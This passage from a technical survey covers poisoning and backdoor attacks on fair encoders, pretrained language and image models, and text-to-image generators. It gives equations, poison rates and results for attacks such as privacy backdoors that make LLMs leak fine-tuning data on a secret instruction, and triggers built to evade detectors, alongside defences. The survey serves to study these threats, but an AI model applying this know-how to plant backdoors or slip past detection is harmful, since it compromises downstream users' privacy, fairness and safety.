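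Suppose a bank turns each customer's record into an embedding and uses it to decide on loans, credit cards and future products. The bank doesn't want any of these decisions to depend on sex, but leaving sex out of the record isn't enough because other entries, such as occupation, partly reveal it. *Fair representation learning* trains an encoder to remove information about a sensitive attribute and keep the rest. One common method trains a second network to predict the attribute from the embedding, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail.

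Let $a$ be the attribute, $z$ the embedding and $g$ any classifier that sees only $z$. Their mutual information then satisfies

$$I(a;z)\ \ge\ I(a;g(z))\ \ge\ 0$$

When a classifier uses only the embedding, its decisions cannot contain more information about sex than the embedding does. If $I(a;z)$, the mutual information between sex and the embedding, is zero, every such classifier approves men and women at the same rate, a condition called *demographic parity*. This guarantee covers the bank's current and future products, so an attacker who biases the encoder removes it from all of them.

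### Poisoning a fair encoder

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, tried to raise $I(a;z)$ by altering a small share of the training records. Their attacker changes only the ordinary entries and leaves the sensitive attribute and the label as they were. If $\Delta$ stands for the changes, $\theta$ for the encoder's weights and $L$ for the victim's training loss, the attacker wants

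$$\max_{\Delta}\ I\big(a;\,z(\theta^*(\Delta))\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)=\arg\min_\theta L(\text{data with changes }\Delta;\,\theta)$$

This is hard because one optimisation is nested inside another. To judge a single set of changes exactly, the attacker would have to train the whole network on it and then calculate a mutual information that has no closed form.

The first simplification uses the fact that $I(a;z)$ is high if a classifier can easily guess the attribute from the embedding. Training such a classifier at every step would be slow, so Liu and colleagues use Fisher's score for how well two groups separate:

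$$s=(\mu_0-\mu_1)^\top(S_0+S_1+cI)^{-1}(\mu_0-\mu_1)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' average embeddings, $S_0$ and $S_1$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how widely each group scatters, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $c$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. In one dimension, the score is roughly the squared distance between the averages divided by the sum of the variances. If women average 0, men average 1 and both variances are 0.5, the score is 1. If the men's average moves to 2, the score rises to 4 and sex becomes much easier to guess.

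The second simplification avoids retraining. The attacker uses a trained copy of the encoder to find which small change to its weights would raise $s$ fastest. They then adjust the poisoned records until ordinary training on them would push the weights in that direction.

Liu and colleagues attacked four fair encoders, each a linear layer or a network with one hidden layer. They used four datasets. Adult has 48,842 US census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute and income above $50,000 as the label. German has 1,000 credit records, with age as the sensitive attribute. The other two cover criminal risk and drug use. At poison rates of 5% to 15% (5% of Adult's training set is about 1,950 records), a simple classifier became better at guessing the sensitive attribute from the embeddings, and in most settings the gap in demographic parity widened. Accuracy on the original task barely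 changed. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in graphs. Four older attacks, which copy records and flip their labels or attributes, were less reliable. On one encoder trained on the German data, only one of these older attacks worked at every poison rate.

The widened gap is the more important result, because extra information about sex in the embedding doesn't make decisions unfair if the classifier ignores it. Liu and colleagues prove that an accurate classifier must become unfair if the attribute comes close to determining the label. But in Adult, most of the uncertainty about people's income remains even when their sex is known, so the evidence of unfairness there comes from the measured gap rather than the proof.

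They also derive a poison rate at which the attack should work. With $P$ poisoned records out of $N$, it is

$$\frac{P}{N}\ \ge\ c_0+\frac{\alpha C\sigma^2}{2n\,\|\nabla s\|^2}+\frac{\alpha C}{2}$$

where $n$ is the batch size (the number of records in each training step), $\alpha$ the learning rate, $\sigma$ the noise in the gradients, $C$ a limit on how quickly the gradients change, and $c_0$ a small constant. Halving the batch size doubles the middle term, which suggests smaller batches as a defence. On Adult, with batches of 256 to 1,024 records, smaller ones weakened the attack on three of the four encoders, as measured by $s$. The paper calls the formula a minimum, but the proof shows only that this rate is enough if the poisoned gradients match well. It doesn't show that a lower rate must fail, so small batches come with no guarantee.

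The tests favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew the encoder's weights, and the victim continued training from those same weights. The attacker could also set any value within the range found in clean data. Many of Adult's 112 columns record yes as 1 and no as 0, so this rule would allow a value such as 0.4, which a simple check would catch. The experiments show that training for fairness doesn't protect a small encoder against tampering. The results can't establish what poison rate a large image or text encoder would require, and no later study appears to have repeated the attack on one.

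An encoder that remains fair can protect the models built on it. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), the attacker doesn't alter the encoder but flips the cancer labels of one sex in the data for a downstream classifier. The study measures the larger of two gaps between the sexes, one in the share of cancers detected and the other in the rate of false alarms. As more of the men's labels were flipped, this gap rose to nearly 1 with ordinary embeddings of CT scans, but it never exceeded 0.046 with embeddings stripped of information about sex. Without that information, the classifier can't learn to make errors only on men. It might instead become less accurate for everyone, which this measure would not reveal.

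### Bias attacks on newer models

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) note that there is little research on deliberate attacks against fairness. Their own attack targets classifiers. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on collaborative training that increased disparity between groups by 90%. For models that combine images and text, two studies from 2026 come closest to an attack on embeddings, but both use triggers and neither starts from an encoder trained for fairness.

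In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) planted a backdoor in models that answer questions about medical images. The backdoor is meant to make the model misdiagnose women when a trigger appears, while still diagnosing men as usual. Training keeps the embeddings of men's images in place when the trigger is added. It pushes the embeddings of women's images away from their usual position into a tight cluster, so that later training moves them as a group instead of scattering them.

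On photographs of skin lesions, the trigger initially left the LLaVA-1.5 model with 11.3% accuracy for women and 60.5% for men. After two rounds of further training, accuracy with the trigger was 62.3% for women and 93.2% for men. Without the trigger it was 96.1% and 95.5%, so an ordinary fairness check at that stage would find almost nothing. A check before the further training would have found a gap of 8.4 percentage points, with women ahead. The trigger is also strong, since it can change each pixel value by up to 48 steps out of 255, six times the limit in the main tests by Pulfer and colleagues. More seriously, Luo and Shu describe an attacker with no access to the later training data, but they also report poisoning 10% of the data "at each stage". If that includes the later rounds, the backdoor's survival is much less surprising.

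Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put a backdoor in the model's code. When a trigger word appears, the code adds a fixed vector to an intermediate embedding. The vector is the difference between the average embeddings of prompts with and without the concept the attacker wants to promote, multiplied by a chosen strength. In image search, this changed the balance of men and women in the results. The tested models included CLIP and the more recent Qwen3-VL. Without the trigger the added vector is zero, so tests on ordinary inputs can't detect the attack. A reviewer can find the backdoor by reading the code, and loading the weights into code from a trusted source would remove the trigger detector.

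### Making private data easier to identify

Developers often download a pretrained model and *fine-tune* it (train it further on their own data). A model usually has a lower loss on records from its training data than on similar new ones, which makes membership inference possible. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) increased this difference by tampering with the model before the victim downloaded it.

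The attacker has a list of target records and wants to know which of them the victim used for fine-tuning. For CLIP, the attacker first trains the model to have an unusually high loss on every target, while also training it on ordinary data to keep its performance normal. When the victim fine-tunes the model, the loss drops sharply on the targets in the victim's data and stays high on the others. Language models were hard to train to such high losses, so the attacker instead makes them memorise every target. Fine-tuning then reinforces the memorisation of targets in the victim's data, while the model partly forgets the rest.

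The table shows the share of targets used in training that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of those not used. GPT-Neo is a small language model, and ClinicalBERT is a text encoder for medical notes.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Identified, untampered (%) | Identified, tampered (%) | Performance after fine-tuning, untampered → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 96.2% → 95.7% accuracy |
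| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 84.4% → 83.4% accuracy |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8 | 50.3 | 75.0% → 74.8% accuracy |
| GPT-Neo, simple invented personal details | 24.2 | 96.3 | 3.19 → 3.19 loss |
| GPT-Neo, more varied personal details | 4.9 | 87.4 | 3.19 → 3.19 loss |
| ClinicalBERT, medical notes | 2.4 | 93.3 | 1.48 → 1.28 loss |

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are in a hospital's training data. At the rates in the last row, an attacker using the untampered model would correctly flag about 2 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 other people, so the flags would be useless. With the tampered model, the attacker would correctly flag 93 and still wrongly flag 99.

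The leak persisted when the victim froze CLIP and trained only a classification layer on top of it. Tampering raised the detection rate from 2.4% to 32.4%, although accuracy fell by about three points. The rate was similar (32.6%) when GPT-Neo was fine-tuned with LoRA, but a more compressed version of LoRA reduced it to 4.9%. The attack also exposed records that were not on the attacker's list, with a detection rate of 66.4% in one test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker therefore needs to know less in advance.

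The language-model results probably overstate the risk for a typical record, because each invented record in the GPT-Neo tests appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The figures for untampered models, however, may be too low, because better methods of membership inference now exist. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a method that identified 14.0% of training records in untampered models at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods. Tampering has to target privacy to help an attacker much. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that ordinary backdoors had little effect.

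### Storing private records in the weights

Feng and Tramèr (2024) recovered the records themselves in *Privacy Backdoors*, a different paper with the same main title. They set some of a network's units as *data traps*. A trap computes $w^\top x+b$ from an input $x$ and outputs zero unless the result is positive, which the attacker arranges to be rare. When a record activates the trap, gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by $-\eta\delta x$ and the bias $b$ by $-\eta\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ measures how strongly the trap's output affects the loss. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$. For example, if the weights change by −0.2 and −0.3 and the bias by −0.1, the record was (2, 3).

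Later records would normally overwrite this trace. Feng and Tramèr therefore connect the trap so that its first activation causes a large update that shuts it for the rest of training. This fails if the model happens to classify the captured record correctly, which has a probability of about 1 in $C$ with $C$ classes.

In a small network with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The attack also recovered recognisable grey pictures from a larger image encoder, ViT-B/32, and nearly complete questions from the text encoder BERT. The fine-tuned models reached 83% and 78% accuracy on their tasks, somewhat less than they would have without traps. Feng and Tramèr report only runs in which the traps didn't ruin the training, arguing that a victim would notice and try again, although they describe success as guaranteed. The attack also works only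 if the victim retrains all the weights, and the attacker usually has to read them afterwards. With query access alone, the attack recovered pictures only from the small network.

A simpler trap, which only one chosen record can activate, reveals with certainty whether that record was in the data after ordinary training. Feng and Tramèr used it to test *differential privacy*, which limits each record's influence on training and adds noise. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small chance of failure. For $\varepsilon=8$, that limit is about 3,000. Some developers accept such large budgets because known attacks revealed much less than the limit allows. In tests on convolutional networks with most weights frozen, the trap revealed nearly as much as the limit allows. A large budget therefore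 offers little protection if the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source.

### Leaks from larger language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested leakage on larger models, but most of those models are text generators released in 2024. There appear to be no tests on current image encoders.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, adapted data traps to federated learning, where a malicious server sends each participant a small module to train. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which mixes each update with earlier ones and would blur a captured record. To avoid this, their design gives each record its own unit, which is active only once. In tests on BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, the attack recovered between 53% and 80% of one participant's records, with almost no change in accuracy. Some recoveries were loose; with AdamW, a variant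 of Adam, average similarity to the original text ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The attacker also needs data similar to the participant's for calibration. In one test, calibrating with general questions instead of medical ones cut recovery to 25%.

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. The behavior persisted after a victim fine-tuned the model on new data. By querying the fine-tuned model, without access to its weights, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, or 94.9% when the questions' first words were known. In one comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the questions from a tampered model and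 9.1% from an untampered one.

Asking the model to repeat its training data can expose the backdoor, unless the secret instruction is a meaningless string. Differential privacy reduced the leak but also greatly reduced performance, and training for longer could make the leak worse. The attack depends on fine-tuning that teaches the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. A developer who trains only on the answers should therefore be much less exposed.

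## Experiments that corrupt image generators

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion contains a text encoder, which converts the user's prompt into embeddings, and a denoiser, which turns random noise into a picture guided by those embeddings. An attacker can corrupt either component, or can alter only the pictures that a developer will later train on. This choice determines where any trigger has to appear and who can put it there.

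### Backdoors in the denoiser

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced one of the first attacks on a denoiser, BadDiffusion. They mainly tested it on models that take no prompt and generate a picture from noise alone. In ordinary training, the program mixes a training picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps, the mixture is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

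where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades out as the noise grows. For a share of the training samples, BadDiffusion uses a different mixture:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The first term contains the attacker's target picture $y$, which fades out as $x_0$ did. The second term, which is new, fades in $r$, an ordinary training picture with the trigger pasted onto it. The third term is the usual noise. By the last step, the target has disappeared, leaving noise added to a picture with the trigger. The denoiser learns to run this process backwards, so it turns noise that carries the trigger into the target.

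If a pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.8 in the target and −0.4 in the trigger, the mixture averages 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 when $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.5. At the end of the noising process it averages −0.4, compared with 0 in ordinary training. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a single value is weak evidence of the trigger. But a trigger of 14 by 14 pixels covers 588 colour values, and if all of them shift by 0.4, their average shifts by about ten times its standard deviation, which a network can easily learn to detect.

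Chou and colleagues took a public model that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further for 50 passes through the data. They did not calculate an attack success rate. Instead, they measured the mean squared error between the generated picture and the target. These are the results for a grey square as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target:

| Poison rate (%) | Error with the trigger | FID without the trigger |
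|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 8.53 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 8.81 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 8.89 |

They conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most cases, but here that rate reduced the error by only a third. The results better support a rate of 10%. On larger pictures of faces, with glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, a rate of 20% cut the error from 0.385 to 0.003, and FID fell from 8.43 to 7.43.

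The extra training, rather than the backdoor, could have improved the model's ordinary pictures and lowered its FID. To test this, the backdoored model should be compared with one that had the same extra training on clean pictures only. Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.59 for such a model and call it better than the original, but that is almost twice the original's 14.83, so there must be a mistake somewhere. A user who checks FID before adopting a model would still have no reason to reject the backdoored one.

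The attack's success also depended on how the user generates pictures. With a stop sign as the trigger and a poison rate of 10%, the error was 0.009 with the original step-by-step method. With DDIM, a popular faster method, it was 0.128, not much below the clean model's 0.148. A successor, VillanDiffusion, covers many of these faster methods, as well as models that take text prompts, according to the benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025).

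### Choosing a better trigger

In BadDiffusion, the attacker picks any convenient trigger. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some triggers work much better than others, and they search for a good one before they poison anything. Let $M(\epsilon+\delta,t)$ be the half-finished picture that a clean model has reached at step $t$ after starting from noise $\epsilon$ plus a trigger $\delta$. The search adjusts $\delta$ to reduce the average of

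$$\|a(t)\,y+b(t)\,\epsilon-M(\epsilon+\delta,t)\|^2$$

Here $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ are the usual weights for the picture and the noise, so the first two terms give the target with the normal amount of noise for that step. The best trigger already pushes the clean model towards the target, because the poisoned training then has less to change. To keep the trigger hard to notice, the search also limits how many values change and by how much.

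The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target. UIBDiffusion is an earlier attack with an invisible trigger.

| Poison rate (%) | VillanDiffusion (%) | UIBDiffusion (%) | TooBad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 5 | 38 | 16 | 98 |
| 10 | 96 | 74 | 99 |

A rate of 0.2% is only 100 pictures. Of the three attacks, TooBad also left the models with the lowest FID on ordinary pictures, although Truong and Le give the scores only in a graph. On faces, it succeeded 98% of the time at a rate of 5%, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion. It did less well on score-based models, another type of diffusion model, where it needed a rate of 25% to succeed 69% of the time.

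The low poison rate is less important than it looks, because the attacker must also change the noising process, which is part of the training program. Someone who can only add a few pictures to another person's collection cannot do that. *TERD* (2024), which proposes a defence, notes that these attackers have access to the training process. An attacker who runs the training can poison as many samples as they like, so TooBad mainly saves them time. After five passes through the data at poison rates of 5% and 10%, it came close to 100% success, while neither of the older attacks worked at all.

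### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has downloaded a model can search for a change to the starting noise that acts like a trigger, then examine the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor. ELIJAH, a defence from 2024, works this way and can also retrain the model to remove the backdoor. TERD and PureDiffusion also reconstruct triggers. Truong and Le, who developed PureDiffusion in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), tested all three defences against TooBad. The table shows the share of backdoor cases that each defence detected.

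| Defence | VillanDiffusion (%) | TooBad without the size limit (%) | TooBad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIJAH | 14.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| TERD | 86.2 | 76.7 | 0 |
| PureDiffusion | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The size limit accounts for most of TooBad's ability to escape detection. All three defences do badly against TooBad, but Truong and Le probably calculate accuracy in some unusual way, because they report an overall accuracy of 0% for each. Taken literally, that would mean the defences also got every clean case wrong, and a defender could simply reverse their answers.

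Chou and colleagues found a simpler defence by accident. At every step, the program estimates the finished picture, and the defence limits the estimate's pixel values to the valid range. For the grey square and the hat at a poison rate of 20%, this raised the error from 0.00001 to 0.109 and hardly changed FID. They suspect it weakens the trigger's influence and warn that a more advanced attack might get around it.

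### Who controls the starting noise

All these attacks on the denoiser have a practical limitation, which is that the trigger has to be in the starting noise. On a victim's computer, that noise normally comes from a random-number generator that the attacker cannot access, so someone who downloads a backdoored model and uses it normally would almost never see the target picture. Attackers can add the trigger on their own computers, but they gain nothing because they already have the picture.

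Attackers could alter the noise if they also controlled the code around the model, but then they would have easier ways to do harm. The objection is weaker for tasks that start from a picture supplied by a user. The evidence is one small test on CIFAR-10, in which Chou and colleagues had a backdoored model repair damaged pictures. It repaired most of them normally but produced the target if the picture contained the stop sign. An attacker could send such a picture to an online repair service, or circulate it and wait for others to do so.

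### Backdoors in the text encoder

An attacker has a better chance of influencing the prompt. People often copy prompts from websites, and prompt-rewriting tools can add characters that nobody notices, as Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Just Enough*.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting exploited this in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023). Their trigger can be a single letter, such as the Cyrillic "о", which looks just like the Latin "o". The attacker starts from a clean text encoder $E$ and trains a copy $E'$. In the version that Chen, Jeong and colleagues use, the loss is

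$$-\,\mathbb{E}_v\cos\big(E'(v),E(v)\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_v\cos\big(E'(v\oplus t),E(y)\big)$$

The first term keeps the embedding of an ordinary prompt $v$ unchanged. The second moves the embedding of a prompt containing the trigger $t$ to that of the attacker's prompt $y$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. BadEncoder attacks image encoders in much the same way. The denoiser needs no changes, because if the user asks for a dog on a bench and the embedding describes a bird on a bench, the denoiser correctly draws a bird. The attacker also needs no images, so a poison rate for training images does not apply.

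*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in which the Rickrolling attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. The attacked model's FID on ordinary prompts was 24.8, compared with 24.5 for the clean model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, but newer generators often have several. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders and a much larger one, T5-XXL. Chen, Jeong and colleagues poisoned every combination of the three to find out how many an attacker needs to poison. They then repeated the attack on the smallest combination that worked, using small LoRA additions, a method they call MELT. It trains between 6 and 11 million parameters, at most 0.2% of the encoders' 5.6 billion. The table gives the results for MELT. The clean model's FID is 24.46.

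| What the attacker wants to change | Encoders needed | ASR (%) | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | All three | 99 | 25.01 |
| One object, such as a dog | Larger CLIP encoder | 99 | 24.78 |
| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 100 | 24.29 |
| An action, such as pointing | Both CLIP encoders | 77 | 24.54 |

The attack that replaces the whole picture worked 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were fully retrained, compared with 98% when all three encoders were. The untouched encoder presumably still passed on what the user had asked for. Several encoders therefore give some protection against an attacker who can replace only one or two of them, but none against an attacker who publishes the complete generator.

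The tests were fairly small, with 50 captions for the attacks on the whole picture and on style, and other models judged whether each attack had succeeded. The trigger is also easy to block, because a service could replace Cyrillic letters in English words before passing the prompt to the encoder.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Filtering characters would not help against SemBD, the attack that Chen, Jiang and colleagues introduce. Its trigger is a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, in whatever words the user describes it. The attack leaves the text encoder alone and edits the layers through which the denoiser reads the text embeddings. Each of these layers multiplies the embedding by two tables of weights. Writing $W$ for a clean table and $W'$ for the attacker's version, training reduces

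$$\|W'c_{\text{trigger}}-Wc_{\text{target}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|W'c_{\text{part}}-Wc_{\text{part}}\|^2$$

where each $c$ is the embedding of a piece of text. The first term gives a description of the trigger scene the same effect as the attacker's target prompt. Training uses several wordings of the scene, and other wordings have similar embeddings, so they set off the backdoor too. The second term uses fragments of the scene, such as a cat in a garden with no butterfly, and keeps their effect unchanged. Without it, incomplete descriptions set off the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With it, the figure was 3%.

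Chen, Jiang and colleagues tried the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 new wordings, and it succeeded on all of them. The attacked model's FID was 23.8, slightly better than the clean model's. The researchers also ran three existing detectors, one of them in two versions, and the table shows how often each raised an alarm. Any alarm on the clean model is a false alarm.

| Detector | Clean model (%) | Rickrolling (%) | SemBD (%) |
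|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8 | 68.6 | 12.0 |
| UFID | 18.7 | 67.5 | 20.1 |
| T2IShield (FTT) | 11.4 | 83.7 | 25.8 |
| T2IShield (CDA) | 5.4 | 69.9 | 2.0 |

For three of the four, the alarm rate for SemBD was about the same as for the clean model or lower, so the defender could learn almost nothing from the alarms. This result depends on the target. T2IShield looks for unusual patterns in how the denoiser attends to the words of the prompt, and a target with several objects avoids these patterns. When the target was a single object, both versions of T2IShield caught at least 98% of the attacks.

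Users can type this trigger on their own, so the attacker does not need access to the victim's computer. However, the attacker cannot choose who sets off the backdoor or when, and users are more likely to discover it by accident. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, prompts that left out the subject of the scene still set off the backdoor 38% of the time.

After further training on clean data, SemBD still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Deleting half of the weights selected by a pruning method stopped the attack completely but doubled FID to 47.5.

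### Watching the denoiser at work

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for backdoors while the model generates a picture. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current picture. With ordinary prompts, the prediction changes by a fairly steady amount from one step to the next. In the backdoored models the researchers examined, a trigger made this change jump at certain steps, as the denoiser shifted from following the prompt to producing the target.

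The defender first measures the difference on 500 clean prompts and records its average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. A new prompt raises an alarm if the difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step. For example, if the average at some step is 0.010, the standard deviation is 0.002 and $k_t$ is 3, the limit is 0.016. The multiplier $k_t$ is larger at steps where the difference normally varies little, because checking many steps with a strict limit would produce many false alarms. An outside auditor can do this with a log of the predictions, without the model's weights.

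On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method distinguished clean prompts from triggered ones with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 75% for NaviT2I, the best competing method. Accuracy was 96% against VillanDiffusion but only 74% against EvilEdit, an attack that edits the same layers as SemBD.

To repair a model, the defender takes one suspicious prompt, writes 100 variations of it, and uses another generator to make a picture for each one. The defender then trains the model to follow these reference pictures, but only at the steps where the alarms occurred. The personalised attack in the last row of the table plants its backdoor with a few pictures.

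| Backdoor | ASR, before → after (%) | FID on ordinary prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100 → 0 | 39.3 → 43.5 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 100 → 0 | 41.2 → 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8 → 4 | 36.3 → 44.4 |
| Personalised attack | 92.9 → 2 | 54.8 → 35.1 |

FID here compares the pictures with those of a clean generator, not with photographs. The repair worsened FID on ordinary pictures by 4 to 8 points for three of the backdoors, but the average hardly changed because FID improved so much for the fourth, the personalised attack. Another limitation is that the reference generator must not have the same backdoor.

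Wang, Gu and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade detection, which trains the backdoored model to keep successive predictions similar. Detection got worse, but the pictures also got worse, with or without the trigger. Rickrolling and SemBD, which they did not test, may be a greater problem. Both make the denoiser treat the user's prompt as a different, normal prompt, so its predictions may look normal too. The low detection accuracy on EvilEdit, which uses a similar trick, fits this explanation.

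A downloaded generator may also contain backdoors from several successive attackers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, found that such backdoors interfere with one another, making each less reliable and degrading the pictures. Their method, Hydra, selects rare trigger words and tests that they do not disturb the other backdoors. With 8 simulated attackers and 500 pairs of original and replacement concepts, it succeeded about 95% of the time. Real attackers who don't know about one another would find it harder to avoid such conflicts.

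### Nightshade

All the attackers so far edit or train the model themselves. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can only post captioned pictures online and wait for a developer to collect them for training. Their attack uses no trigger and aims to make an ordinary word such as "dog" produce cats for every user.

In the simplest version, the attacker posts pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 of these were enough to corrupt one concept, but a person or a program that compares pictures with captions can easily find them. Nightshade hides the mismatch by exploiting the way many generators compress each training picture into an embedding and train the denoiser only on the embeddings. It makes small changes to a picture of a dog so that its embedding resembles that of a cat. People still see a correctly labelled dog, but the denoiser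 learns to associate the word "dog" with something close to a cat. Kos and colleagues used the same kind of change to make an autoencoder rebuild the wrong picture. Nightshade's pictures also all push training in the same direction, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can change what SDXL generates for a concept. With 50, an attack had a high probability of making the model generate cows when prompted for cars. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons. After 250 attacks on different concepts, SDXL could no longer generate meaningful pictures of anything.

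They say so few poisoned pictures are enough because each concept is rare in the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. But 0.04% of 600 million is still 240,000 pictures, and "dog", at 0.1%, has about 600,000. A hundred poisoned pictures could hardly outweigh those if a developer trained a new model on the whole collection. The attack is more likely to work on a developer who updates an existing model with a smaller set of new pictures, which is a common practice.

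The success of Carlini and Terzis's backdoors in CLIP depended more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the data. However, clean pictures almost never contain the trigger patch, so they didn't contradict the false association. Nightshade's poisoned samples have to compete with every correct picture of the targeted concept, such as a dog, so the number that worked in its experiments is less likely to be enough for larger collections.

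### Protecting artists, and removing the protection

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a defence for artists, film studios and publishers. Owners can ask companies not to collect their work but cannot enforce the request. If some pictures online are poisoned, a company that ignores the request risks damaging its model.

Nightshade differs in this way from Glaze, an earlier tool with the same first author. Glaze tries to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on 10 to 20 of an artist's pictures to copy that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) reports more than 740,000 downloads between March and June 2023, which shows that artists were interested in this kind of protection, but not how many protected pictures they posted or whether any company trained on them.

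The protection lasts only if the changes survive whatever a developer does to the pictures. Smoothing the pixels did not defeat Glaze in its creators' tests. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) used a stronger method, noisy upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a generator to produce a cleaner, larger version. The study found that Glaze 2.0 protected against noisy upscaling no better than the previous version did, although its changes were more visible. This test of Glaze 2.0 used the work of one cartoon artist and did not include Nightshade.

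LightShed, a 2025 tool, works on both. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it converts a picture into an embedding that suppresses the picture's content and amplifies the pattern of a protective change. From this embedding it estimates the change $\hat\delta$, subtracts it to get a cleaned picture $x-\hat\delta$, and scores how likely the picture is to have been protected.

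If a company detects protected pictures and discards them, the artist has still achieved the original aim of keeping the work out of training. The protection fails only if the company cleans the pictures and trains on them. A company that just wants to avoid poison can also tolerate many false alarms, since losing some harmless pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions matters little. Nightshade is therefore more convincing as a way to keep pictures out of training than as a way to damage the models of a company that looks for it.

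### A logo without a trigger

In *Silent Branding*, an attack from 2025, the attacker edits a logo into training pictures so that it looks like a natural part of the scene. A generator trained on these pictures then adds the logo to its own, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The attack needs neither a trigger nor a particular word to corrupt.

Most of the defences above would be of little use against this attack. It has no trigger to reconstruct, and Backdoor Sentinel's comparison with clean prompts relies on the model behaving normally on them. A small logo on a cup or a shirt is also unlikely to raise FID much. A developer could look for the same small pattern in many unrelated pictures, in the training data or the generator's output, but would first have to suspect it was there.

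## Experiments that follow corrupted images and tables into other models

The attacks on image generators described above mostly target the person who asks for a picture. When a generator supplies synthetic data, people may never look at the individual pictures, and the damage appears only in a downstream model or in the statistics of a released dataset. The generator has to learn the corruption and reproduce it, and the downstream model then has to learn it from the generator's output.

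### A generator that taints one class

Most backdoors in a denoiser need a trigger in the starting noise, which an attacker normally can't access. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, avoid this problem with a backdoor that activates by chance. Their attacker trains and publishes a generator that makes pictures of a requested class, such as stop signs. A developer downloads it to produce extra training pictures. Most are normal, but some pictures of one class, the victim class, contain the attacker's mark. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to react to the mark.

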